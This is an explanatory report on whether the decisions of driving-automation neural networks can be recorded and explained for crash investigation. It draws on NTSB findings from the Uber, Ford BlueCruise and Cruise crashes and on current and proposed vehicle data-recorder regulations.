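# Can the internal decisions of deep neural networks be logged and explained well enough for accident investigation?

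## What does an accident investigator need to know about a neural network's decision?

A deep neural network computes its output with millions of numbers learned from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. Cars and robotaxis use these networks to find other road users in camera, radar and laser data, and increasingly to plan where to drive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, dates the first fatal crash with driving automation engaged to 2016, in Williston, Florida, on its page *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. In MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, from the same year, the roboticist Karl Iagnemma warned that a car run end to end by one learned system would be hard to examine because its output is "a fairly inscrutable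 function".

How far that warning holds depends on what investigators want from the network. Recording its data, understanding the data and proving what caused the crash are separate tasks, and it is easy to mistake success at one for success at another. Investigators can have a complete recording of the network's numbers that nobody understands. They can also understand much of what the network computed and still be unable to show that any of it caused the crash.

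### From pixels to a score

What can be recorded is easiest to see in convolutional networks, which process images. To a computer, a greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. The network slides small grids of learned numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies every number in the filter by the brightness value underneath and adds up the products. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, likens this to template matching, because the sum is large where the patch of image resembles the filter.

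Take a patch of nine pixels in which a dark surface (brightness 1) meets a bright one (brightness 9), and a filter that responds to that kind of edge:

```
 patch          filter
1  1  9       -1   0   1
1  1  9       -1   0   1
1  1  9       -1   0   1
```

Each row contributes (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 9) = 8, so the three rows give 24. The network adds a learned constant, the bias, which is −4 here, giving 20. It then replaces any negative result with zero, which leaves 20 unchanged. In symbols, a = max(0, Σwx + b), where x stands for the pixel values, w for the numbers in the filter and b for the bias. On a patch of even brightness, the products cancel, the bias makes the sum −4, and the result is 0. An edge running from bright to dark gives −28, so the result is also 0.

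The filter's numbers and the bias are weights. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers for many examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After that, the weights stay fixed while the network runs, and every car with the same software has the same weights. The 20 is an activation, a number computed for this patch of this image, so the activations at the moment of a crash are specific to that crash.

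An activation also discards information. The middle column of the filter is all zeros, so the three pixels under it could have any brightness and the activation would still be 20. Nobody can tell from the 20 whether the filter was over the side of a truck, the border of a shadow or a painted line.

Sliding one filter over the whole picture produces a map of activations, and a layer has many filters. AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, has 96 in its first layer. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the layer has about 35,000, not counting biases. The next layer's filters slide over those maps instead of the pixels, and combine edges into corners and curves. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Shahroudnejad describes units in much higher layers that respond to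 something as abstract as a cat's face.

Filters quickly become harder to interpret in deeper layers. A person can draw a first-layer filter as a small picture because its weights line up with pixels, and these pictures show slanted edges and pairs of opposing colours. The same drawing of a second-layer filter means very little, because its weights apply to the outputs of other filters.

The network's last layers produce one score per category. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for "vehicle", 1.0 for "bicycle" and 0.1 for "pedestrian". A standard formula called softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The program reports the category with the largest share, "vehicle". The shares add up to 1 and look like probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that labels with a share of 0.66 are right 66 percent of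 the time.

Language models and many newer driving models use a different design, the transformer. It cuts its input into pieces (fragments of words, or small squares of an image) and represents each piece as a list of numbers. While a convolutional filter combines only neighbouring values, a transformer layer can combine each piece with pieces anywhere else in the input or, in most language models, anywhere earlier in the text. In a step called attention, the layer computes a score for how strongly one piece should influence another and mixes the lists in proportion to those scores. The mixing proportions are activations, so the paths that information takes through the network change from one input to the next. A language model outputs a score for each possible next fragment of text. The program picks a fragment, appends it and runs the network again, so a long answer can take thousands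 of runs. The investigator still works with fixed weights and momentary activations, but there is much more data, and less of it corresponds to a place in an image.

### The network inside the vehicle

Several steps separate a label such as "vehicle" from a braking command. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides a self-driving system into three parts: perception, planning and prediction, and control. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. It includes tracking, which links detections over time so that the system can work out each object's speed and direction. Planning and prediction estimate where other road users will go and choose a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. A modular system keeps these parts separate, while an end-to-end system replaces most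 of them with one network. Kuznietsov and colleagues judge errors harder to trace in an end-to-end system.

Current systems mix the two designs. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes one component that fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for fast reactions, and another, a vision-language model, for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories. Information passes between the components as explicit items, such as objects and road elements, and as embeddings, which are long lists of activations with no readable meaning of their own. An investigator with access to the logs could read the explicit items more or less directly, but not the embeddings.

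Waymo also runs a separate onboard check on every proposed trajectory. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo says it has this check because pure end-to-end systems are opaque. The check enforces physical limits and traffic law, but Waymo describes it as an AI-based system too, so its decisions might also need explaining after a crash. The chipmaker NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end system with a second, safety-certified perception and planning system. With designs like these, an investigator has to establish which part was in control before asking what any network computed.

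A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018 shows how much can happen between a classification and a car's movement. A test vehicle running Uber's own driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. According to the NTSB, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but whenever her label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. When the system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, another rule suppressed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system would brake at its permitted maximum only if this could prevent the collision. Because this was not possible, the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gently.

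Engineers chose all of those rules, and even a perfect account of how the classifier arrived at its labels would have missed them. Ford made a similar choice to Uber's. The NTSB found in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) that the adaptive cruise control involved in two fatal crashes in 2024 was designed so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow the car for stationary vehicles it had detected.

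### What a safety investigation is for

Under its investigation procedures (2022), the NTSB establishes the facts of an accident, determines one or more probable causes, and issues recommendations to prevent a similar one. It does not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. *Annex 13* (2024), the standard set by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation body, likewise makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation. Section 61 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, marked in the published text as not yet in force, gives inspectors the purpose of identifying, understanding and reducing risk, not establishing blame or liability.

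A safety investigator needs to know what to change in the other vehicles running the same software as the one that crashed, and that change may have little to do with whoever was most at fault. A court can justly close a case by finding that somebody was careless, even if thousands of vehicles still run the same weights. On the day of the Tempe crash, the rest of Uber's fleet of that model was using the same software.

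It also explains why investigators look for more than one cause. In Tempe, the NTSB's findings covered the human operator, who was looking down toward her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash, Uber's weak oversight of its operators, the system's failure to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the decision to switch off Volvo's own automatic braking without fully replacing it. The agency ruled out other possible causes, including operator fatigue and the car's mechanical condition. According to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, an investigation usually takes 12 to 24 months, and analysis of one set of data may send investigators back to the manufacturer for more, so a question about a network can easily come up a year after the crash.

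### Four questions, each harder than the last

To know what the system received, an investigator needs the sensor data or something close to it. Video is a poor substitute. In the Tempe crash, the footage misrepresented both the data available to the system and what a person could have seen. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but she becomes visible in the forward camera recordings only about 2 seconds before impact. When NTSB investigators visited the site at the same hour of night, they could see considerably better than the dash-camera footage suggests.

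*What did the system conclude?* Investigators need the timestamped outputs of each stage of the software, which is all "conclude" means here. Sensor data alone are not enough, because different software would interpret the same lidar returns differently. Uber supplied the outputs, and the NTSB's timeline shows the label changing between "vehicle" and "other" several times, then to "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again, but never to "pedestrian". Until the last second and a half, the system predicted that the object would either stay still or move along the neighbouring lane, clear of the car in both cases.

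To explain why the system reached a conclusion, investigators need to know the mechanism as well as the outputs. In Tempe they had some of it. The bad path predictions followed from the rule about discarded history, which anyone could understand once Uber had disclosed it. The NTSB also traced the missing "pedestrian" label to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. But the timeline does not show what in the lidar returns changed the label from "vehicle" to "other" at one moment and to "bicycle" at another. The reason for a rule written by engineers can usually be found in a document or recalled by someone, but whatever reason exists for a learned classifier's output is spread across its weights and activations.

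An investigator needs to know what change would have prevented the harm, which requires evidence about an event that never took place. Volvo simulated the crash with its own automatic braking switched on, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. This strongly supports keeping Volvo's braking system on as a backup, but it doesn't prove that she would have lived, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed.

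Volvo's simulation did not require an explanation of the labels. Investigators can sometimes find a good fix around a network without understanding its inner workings, so explanation is not always indispensable. It matters more when engineers repair the network itself. If they retrain a classifier on thousands of pictures of people pushing bicycles, but the real problem was how it handled sparse lidar returns at night, the next crash may look just like the last.

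Investigators have the same needs outside vehicles. For AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) groups the information they need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools. It adds that investigators may have to reconstruct an incident to learn which internal features explain the model's behaviour.

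### Faithful and merely plausible

An answer to the "why" question can sound right and be wrong. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if a reasonable person finds it convincing. Explanations are often both, but they can be either one without the other.

An explanation of a network's decision can be plausible without being faithful to what caused the decision. If a car brakes sharply next to a cyclist who is passing a bright billboard, most people would accept that it braked for the cyclist. But if the activations behind the braking came from the billboard, and the car would have braked on an empty road, the faithful explanation is the billboard. The original footage fits both explanations, so it can't settle which is right. One way to find out is to edit the cyclist out of the recorded images, run the network again and check whether it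 still outputs a braking command.

Kuznietsov and colleagues' definitions reflect this gap. They call a system explainable if it gives an explanation along with its output, but caution that the explanation "may not accurately reflect the causal chain" behind that output. They call a decision justifiable if someone can say why it was good, even if they can't say how the system computed it. Traceability is the strictest of the three and requires that an external auditor be able to follow the causal chain from input to output. By their definition, no system that relies on a black box is traceable. They also warn against confusing importance with causation, which matters for attribution maps, the heatmaps that score how much each part of an image contributed to an output.

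An investigator needs more than the plausible explanation that might satisfy a passenger, because a plausible but wrong explanation could lead to the wrong repair. Suppose a car fails to brake for a stopped truck. Dirt may have covered the camera, the network may have labelled the truck as an overhead sign, the tracker may have dropped a correct detection, or the planner may have received the detection but had a rule against braking for it. Each of these faults calls for a different remedy, and an investigator could not tell them apart from a log of speed and brake pressure alone.

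A record or explanation is useful for accident investigation if it lets an outsider rule out rival causes and choose a fix that works. Outsiders need to be able to do this because the manufacturer has both the best access and the most to lose. In Tempe, the NTSB had to ask Uber for a playback of the sensor data. Even an explanation that rules out every rival cause on paper can lead to a fix that prevents nothing, and nobody will know until someone tests it.

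## What have investigators found out from recorded outputs alone?

Almost everything that investigators have published about driving systems involved in crashes rests on stored outputs such as labels, distances, predicted paths and braking requests. Investigators can read these without interpreting the network's activations. How much they can learn depends on which outputs the manufacturer chose to keep and whether the recorder worked. Two crashes eight days apart in 2024 differed sharply in how well the recorder worked.

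### The two Ford crashes

Both cars were 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a partial driving automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways as long as they watch the road. In San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, one was travelling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of an interstate, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia on March 3, the other was travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a stopped Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of the Hyundai and the Prius. Both crashes happened at night, and the two Fords ran the same software version. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered away.

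The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes what data each Ford kept. An airbag module stored five seconds of speed, pedal and steering data, and recorded whether automatic emergency braking was switched on and whether the car had requested it. The driver monitoring system's module stored where the driver was looking. Ford designed a third module, the BlueCruise module, to save data from the last two seconds before a crash, including any vehicle detected ahead, the confidence in that detection and a few pictures from the forward camera.

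In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had suddenly lost power, but police footage shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, so at least part of the car still had power. The NTSB never determined why the module failed. Ford also collects some data wirelessly, but the program that covers BlueCruise stopped five and a half minutes before impact. Another program, which covers only driver monitoring, stopped six seconds before impact.

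So the investigators had no camera images of the road, no radar data and no detections. They did know that emergency braking was enabled and that the car never requested it. The first fact rules out one other explanation, that the driver had switched the braking off. The NTSB also takes the missing request to mean that the system had detected no forward hazard. That inference is weaker, because in Philadelphia the same software detected the stopped car and still didn't request braking. The airbag module would have recorded the same two entries whether the San Antonio car missed the Honda entirely, mistook it for a road sign, or detected it with too little confidence to act.

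The BlueCruise module did work in Philadelphia. It took five readings a second, and the relevant part is short enough to print almost whole:

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle recorded ahead | Distance | Sideways offset | Confidence (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Moving | 233 ft | 15 ft right | 0 |
| 1.8 | Moving | 233 ft | 16 ft right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | – | – | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary | 49 ft | 1.5 ft left | 0 |
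| 0.2 | Stationary | 26 ft | 2.4 ft left | 0 |
| 0 | Stationary | 0 ft | 3.1 ft left | 0 |

The NTSB worked out that the first two rows probably describe a different vehicle, although they seem to show the software mistaking the Elantra for a moving car. Two seconds before impact, the Ford was about 209 feet from the Elantra, but the recorded object was 233 feet ahead and one lane to the right. The module had also calculated 7.3 seconds to a collision with that object, which means the Ford was closing on it at about 22 mph. The Ford was travelling at 71 mph, so the object was moving at almost 50 mph. Investigators needed evidence from outside the car's data to interpret these rows. Tyre marks and a police report pointed to a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars.

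For about the next second, the log shows no vehicle within 150 metres, although the Ford closed on the Elantra from roughly 170 feet to 60. These rows are marked "moving" in the raw data, but that is only the default value when no vehicle is detected. The Elantra appears in the log 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, and emergency braking requires 5. In the last fifth of a second, too late to help, the system requested a collision warning. The module records requests but not whether the car carried them out, so nobody knows whether the driver got the warning.

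A stored picture taken a second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead, with what looks like a person standing beside it. A human can see the car even though the picture is only 120 by 160 pixels, yet the camera software registered no threat, and the entries that would indicate a blocked camera were normal. The NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from radar alone, but this is an inference because the detection entries combine camera and radar into one result. Manufacturers are reluctant to rely on radar alone for emergency braking because it also picks up bridges and overpasses.

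The data don't show why the camera software missed a car that was plainly in view. One obvious possibility is that the Elantra's tail lights were off, because Ford warns in its manual that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night. But the pictures are too coarse to show whether the lights were on or only reflecting the Ford's headlights. Two seconds of data are also too few to establish when the Genesis moved aside, so it is unclear whether it blocked the Ford's view of the Elantra until the last moment.

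Ford's driver monitoring system also made errors, and investigators could explain these errors simply, by how the system treats a driver's gaze. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for about one second of the last five, in three short glances. The system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence because a forward glance of as little as 0.2 seconds restarts the distraction timer. In Philadelphia, the system rated the driver attentive with high confidence, though the saved photograph shows her holding what appears to be a phone in front of her. The NTSB, which also examined the system with a test driver, found that it does not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in the line of sight.

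### A design rule that explains only part of the failure

Another such finding was a rule that stops Ford's cruise control from slowing for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. The owner's manual doesn't mention this rule, which counts a vehicle as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Ford chose the limit because the sensors are more likely to misclassify signs, overpasses and bridge supports as stopped cars at long range, and braking suddenly when nothing is there endangers the traffic behind.

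Investigators needed only each car's speed and a description of the design to apply the rule to these crashes. Both cars were traveling above 65 mph, so the cruise control would not have slowed for the Honda or the Elantra no matter how well the sensors detected them. The lost data does not make this conclusion any less certain for San Antonio than for Philadelphia.

But the rule doesn't cover emergency braking, a separate function that, according to the manual, responds to vehicles ahead at any speed the car can reach. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to be confident enough to brake for a stationary car at night and at highway speed. That describes current technology in general and doesn't establish what happened in either car. Removing the 65 mph limit might not have helped in Philadelphia either, because the cruise control also slows only for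 objects that the sensors have accepted as hazards, and the Elantra first appears in the log when the Ford was 49 feet away.

The NTSB used track tests and calculations to judge what would have prevented the deaths. A car braking as hard as it can needs about 146 feet to stop from 62 mph. If the San Antonio car had begun braking 146 feet from the Honda, it would have hit it at about 39 mph instead of 74. According to a study the agency cites, that difference cuts the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. The calculation is a good argument for better emergency braking, but it assumes timely detection, which did not happen in this crash.

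In both crashes, the NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. In San Antonio, where it had no detection data, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, where it had some detection data, the contributing factors were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to tie its speed-limiting function to BlueCruise. So having more perception data did not lead to a more detailed finding about perception. The agency had better evidence about speed and a clearer remedy for it.

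### What Uber's log adds, and what it leaves out

The test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 recorded far more. Uber gave investigators data from the whole trip, which included about 39 minutes on public roads. For each change in the system's output, the timeline gives the label, the sensor it was based on, the predicted path and the planned response. The system first labelled the woman a vehicle, based on radar, and less than half a second later an unknown object, based on lidar.

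The timeline suggests that the rule about discarded history was not the only cause of the bad path predictions. Between 3.9 and 1.5 seconds before impact, whenever the label stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, because it normally assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles found in a lane. The available history was never much longer than a second, so it may have had little effect. Still, the wrong labels were pushing the prediction towards the wrong path, and fixing the history rule alone might not have been enough.

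That makes the missing "pedestrian" label more important. The explanation that the design had not considered jaywalkers comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* on the Tempe car. But the rules in that report concern the goals that the software assigned to objects after classifying them, so they explain a bad prediction better than a bad label. In its final report, the NTSB adds that the software could predict a midblock crossing for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. What in the classifier prevented that classification is still unexplained.

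Uber ran the sensor data from its crash through a newer version of its software, from September 2018, which nobody could do for the Ford crashes. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version labelled the woman correctly at about 88 metres, about 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The recorded data therefore contained enough information to recognise her, so it is hard to blame the darkness or the range of the sensors.

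The test is weaker evidence about the cause. The newer software kept an object's history when its label changed, no longer held back emergency braking for a second, could brake more abruptly, and included other changes. Uber ran the simulation itself, and the report describes no run that tested one change at a time. The result supports the claim that the new version would have prevented this death, but it doesn't show which change was responsible or why the old classifier failed.

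### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise commissioned two outside reports, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines. The result answers the question of what the system concluded in more detail than is available for most crashes:

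- The car had been tracking the woman for more than 30 seconds when, 4.8 seconds before it hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software did not consider the possibility that the two might collide.
- It stopped tracking her 2.0 seconds before impact, after the Nissan had struck her. The "pedestrian" label came and went until 0.3 seconds before impact.
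- She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking at that moment would have avoided her, but the car sped up slightly.
- The command to brake came 0.25 seconds before impact. What triggered it was a detection of occupied space ahead, which the software treated as a possible person.
- After the impact, the collision detection system registered a side impact. The car came to a stop and moved off again 0.05 seconds later.

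Investigators explained the last step best. According to a recall document published by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whether a Cruise car stayed put or pulled over depended partly on where its software located the impact. To assess the impact, the software used tracking data from just before it, when most of the woman's body was hidden from the lidar. A passage of the technical report quoted by The Autopian says that the lidar sensors had only her raised leg in view, bent out towards the next lane. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car also failed to identify that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

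In this case, investigators traced a harmful action to a wrong conclusion, and that conclusion to a specific limitation in the input. The NTSB could not do this in either Ford crash. The investigators learned less about why the system failed to track the woman using its cameras. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the car's final stop, and the software briefly detected her legs, but it never classified or tracked them. Koopman's statement that the system "was not up to the tracking challenge" does not explain why it failed.

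Even with all these timestamps, people disagreed about the cause. Quinn Emanuel's report stressed that the accident would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman first. Koopman calls this narrowly true but objects that a robotaxi has to cope with other people's mistakes. He also criticises the car for accelerating from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman crossed its lane, even though the software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Both sides accept the data but disagree about which of several necessary conditions deserves a remedy, and logging cannot settle that.

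A good record also helps outsiders only if they see it. Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging.

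### Do logged outputs usually suffice?

These cases support a practical argument for logging the output of each stage of the software, but not the internal workings of the networks. After a crash, investigators usually know what was on the road, so they can compare each stage's output with reality, in order from detection and labelling through tracking and prediction to planning. The first stage that turned good input into bad output is the one to repair. If engineers can't repair it, they can often add a safeguard after it.

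The record so far supports this argument quite well, because nobody needed to examine a network's weights or activations to decide what to change. Uber changed how its system handled tracking history and emergency braking, Cruise issued a recall over how its cars responded to collisions, and the NTSB asked Ford to make its driver monitoring count repeated short distractions.

A log of malfunctions would have been nearly useless in these crashes, though, because none of the investigations found a broken part in the driving system that explained the crash. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the Tempe trip. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car. After the 2026 report on BlueCruise, a Ford spokesperson said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures", KVIA reported. The harm came from software that was running normally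 but producing bad outputs, so investigators need at least the outputs.

The argument starts to fail when the faulty stage is a learned one. In Tempe, the failure can be traced only as far as a classifier that never produced the right label. In Philadelphia, it can be traced to camera software that registered no threat from a car 100 feet away, and in San Francisco to a tracker that lost a woman it had followed for half a minute. Investigators can say that each of these stages failed and when, but not why, and the repair depends on the cause. In Philadelphia, the cause might have been the darkness, the state of the tail lights, the slight angle of the Elantra, the person next to it or the Genesis that had just moved away. Any of these could have produced the same rows in the log.

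Engineers can partly get around this by checking whether the failure recurs. Waymo recalled its software in 2025 because its robotaxis had failed to stop for school buses as the law requires, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Opening a query doesn't mean the agency has found the repair inadequate. Part of the answer will come from simply observing whether the updated cars stop. If some don't, the logs of each stage should help show whether the software failed to recognise the bus, missed its stop signal, or detected both but still planned to drive on. But testing by recurrence is slow, and it puts children on public roads at risk if the repair has failed. It also can't show that a repair will work in situations that haven't come up yet.

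### When one network does everything

This method depends on the software having stages. An end-to-end network may produce nothing readable between the sensor data and the planned path. If Uber's car had worked that way, investigators would have had the sensor data, the speed and the path, and they could have seen that the car made no plan to avoid the woman until it was too late. They could not have told whether the network had failed to register her, treated her as a parked object, expected her to stay in the neighbouring lane, or represented her correctly but given her too little weight. Uber would also have had no written rule about discarded history to find and change.

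If the car had saved its sensor data, engineers could still run the network again on altered versions of the scene, or run newer software on the same scene, as Uber did. They could also train a network to produce a list of detected objects alongside the path. The log would then look much like Uber's, but the list could mislead because the path need not depend on it. The network might list a pedestrian correctly but compute the path from activations that barely reflected her presence. Some planners avoid this by forcing the path to depend on human-readable concepts, though this constrains their design.

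The San Antonio crash gives some idea of such an investigation. The Ford did have separate stages, but after the BlueCruise module failed, investigators had only the car's speed and steering, the driver's gaze and the absence of a braking request to work from. They still established that the driver was distracted, found a flaw in how the car monitored him, and identified the 65 mph rule. But they could say only that the car was unable "to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle ahead". Detecting and responding are different stages, and the surviving data can't show which one failed. BlueCruise requires a supervising driver, so the NTSB could explain most of the crash through his behaviour, which would not be possible for a robotaxi with no driver.

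## What must recorders store, and who can read them?

No American rule required the Ford in San Antonio to record images of the road, the objects it had detected, or whether BlueCruise was on. Ford chose to install the module that failed there and the one that worked in Philadelphia. In both cars, the only recorder covered by a federal standard was the event data recorder (EDR), which stores speed, braking and similar data around the time of a crash.

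### Crash recorders in ordinary cars

The American standard, 49 CFR Part 563, sets out what an event data recorder (EDR) must record if a car has one, but doesn't require manufacturers to fit one. The NTSB cites an estimate that 99.5 percent of passenger vehicles from model year 2021 have EDR capability. The required data describe the car and its occupants: speed, throttle, brake, seat belts, airbags, and how abruptly the crash changed the car's speed.

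In December 2024, NHTSA lengthened the required recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raised the rate from 2 readings a second to 10. At the San Antonio car's speed, a car travels 55 feet between readings at the old rate and 11 feet at the new one, so investigators will be able to reconstruct braking and swerving much more precisely. But the amendment added nothing about automation, so a recorder can meet the new standard without showing whether a person or a computer was steering.

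The NTSB had been asking for that information since 2017, after its investigation of the Williston crash. In late 2024, NHTSA planned to take a first formal step towards adding data on partial automation to Part 563, but it dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB called the inaction "alarming" and replaced its old recommendations with a new one. In a letter of April 14, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require every new car capable of partial automation to record at least four things:

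- whether the system was available
- whether it was engaged or had refused to activate
- what alerts it gave the driver
- any faults in the automation, driver monitoring, emergency braking and related functions

From these entries, a police officer could learn whether automation was on, which nobody could establish in the Ford crashes without the manufacturer's help. They would be much less useful for explaining why the car hit something. In Philadelphia, they would have shown a system that was available, engaged and apparently free of faults. The NTSB counts hazard detection among the critical information that carmakers record inconsistently, but does not include detections on its minimum list. It has not asked NHTSA to require log entries like those showing that the Elantra appeared only 0.4 seconds before impact.

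European rules already go further on automation. The EU has required event data recorders in new models of passenger car since July 2022 and in all new passenger cars since July 2024. According to the NTSB, these recorders must store the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system, including adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering, which in effect covers partial automation.

UN Regulation 160, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out the technical details. It does not cover recording the vehicle identification number, the location, information about the driver, or the date and time of the event. This protects drivers' privacy, but it means investigators need other evidence to match a recording to a particular crash. Manufacturers also do not have to fit a sensor solely to record an item on the regulation's list of data.

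A UN working group is revising these rules. In March 2026 it chose 10 readings a second over 2 for the next version, according to its records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Manufacturers had objected to the burden of the higher rate, while regulators wanted the extra detail to reconstruct accidents.

### The recorder for automated driving

For cars that drive themselves, UN rules provide for a second kind of recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The first to require one was UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that drive within a lane until they prompt the driver to take over. Under that regulation, the DSSAD records when the system switched on or off, when it prompted the driver to take over, when it began and ended an emergency manoeuvre, and when it had a severe failure. Investigators can use these records to establish whether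 the driver or the system was driving at each moment, but not what the system had detected.

Doherty (2021) quotes a UN framework document that called for data usable "to establish the cause of any crash". By September 2022, the working group had narrowed its main aim to monitoring overall safety performance and identifying when the automated system was in control (GlobalAutoRegs, *EDR/DSSAD informal group*, 2022). Others could use the data for further purposes, such as settling liability.

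In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems in general. It is not yet in force. On July 30, the United Nations (2026) notified governments that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of participating countries objected within six months. A parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, is for a different but overlapping group of countries that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start bringing all or part of such a text into its own law, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

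The DSSAD in the new rules stores much more than its predecessor. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of record. The first, as before, is a list of timed events, including activation, deactivation, fallback responses, and any departure from the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. The second is a continuous record of the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. In February 2026, the working group agreed on a definition of "detected objects" for this second record. It later made pictures mandatory, from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

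| Rule or proposal | Where it stands | What the recorder must store |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | In force, amended 2024 | Speed, brake, throttle, belts, airbags |
| UN Regulation 160 (used by the EU) | In force | Similar data, plus the state of safety systems |
| NTSB proposal for Part 563 | Recommended 2026 | Automation status, driver alerts, faults |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force | Timed changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, failures |
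| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting entry into force | Timed events, vehicle motion, sensor information, detected objects, pictures |

Nothing in this table comes from inside a neural network. A detected object is an output, and a picture is at best part of the input. The published summaries of the new DSSAD rules mention no weights or activations. In Philadelphia, a recorder of this kind would have given investigators seven seconds of pictures instead of two, which might well have shown when the Genesis moved out of the way. But the investigators still could not have said why the camera software missed the Elantra. Even a picture clear enough for a person to recognise a car may not be the exact data the network received.

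The group has also postponed work on recording near misses to a second phase, because members want to clarify what counts as a near miss and how much recording them would improve safety. These records would be valuable because a network that almost fails to notice a pedestrian provides similar evidence to one that does fail, without anyone getting hurt. As of February 2026, the group had not decided whether the storage must withstand fire.

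End-to-end systems raise a harder problem because they may have no list of detected objects to store. Japan has since collected the views of governments and companies on such systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, respondents broadly agreed that Regulation 185 can apply to end-to-end driving and that explainability matters for finding root causes. Japan proposes to study explainability further and to discuss whether the regulation needs amending. Regulators have not yet added a required recorder entry to address the problem.

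Industry has also written voluntary lists. SAE's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* recommends 39 data elements that show what the system "saw" and "did". SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) adds a common format, on the grounds that the driving system may be the only source of information about a collision. What the system saw and did corresponds to the first two things an investigator needs, its input and its conclusions, but does not show why it reached those conclusions.

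### Logging duties for AI in general

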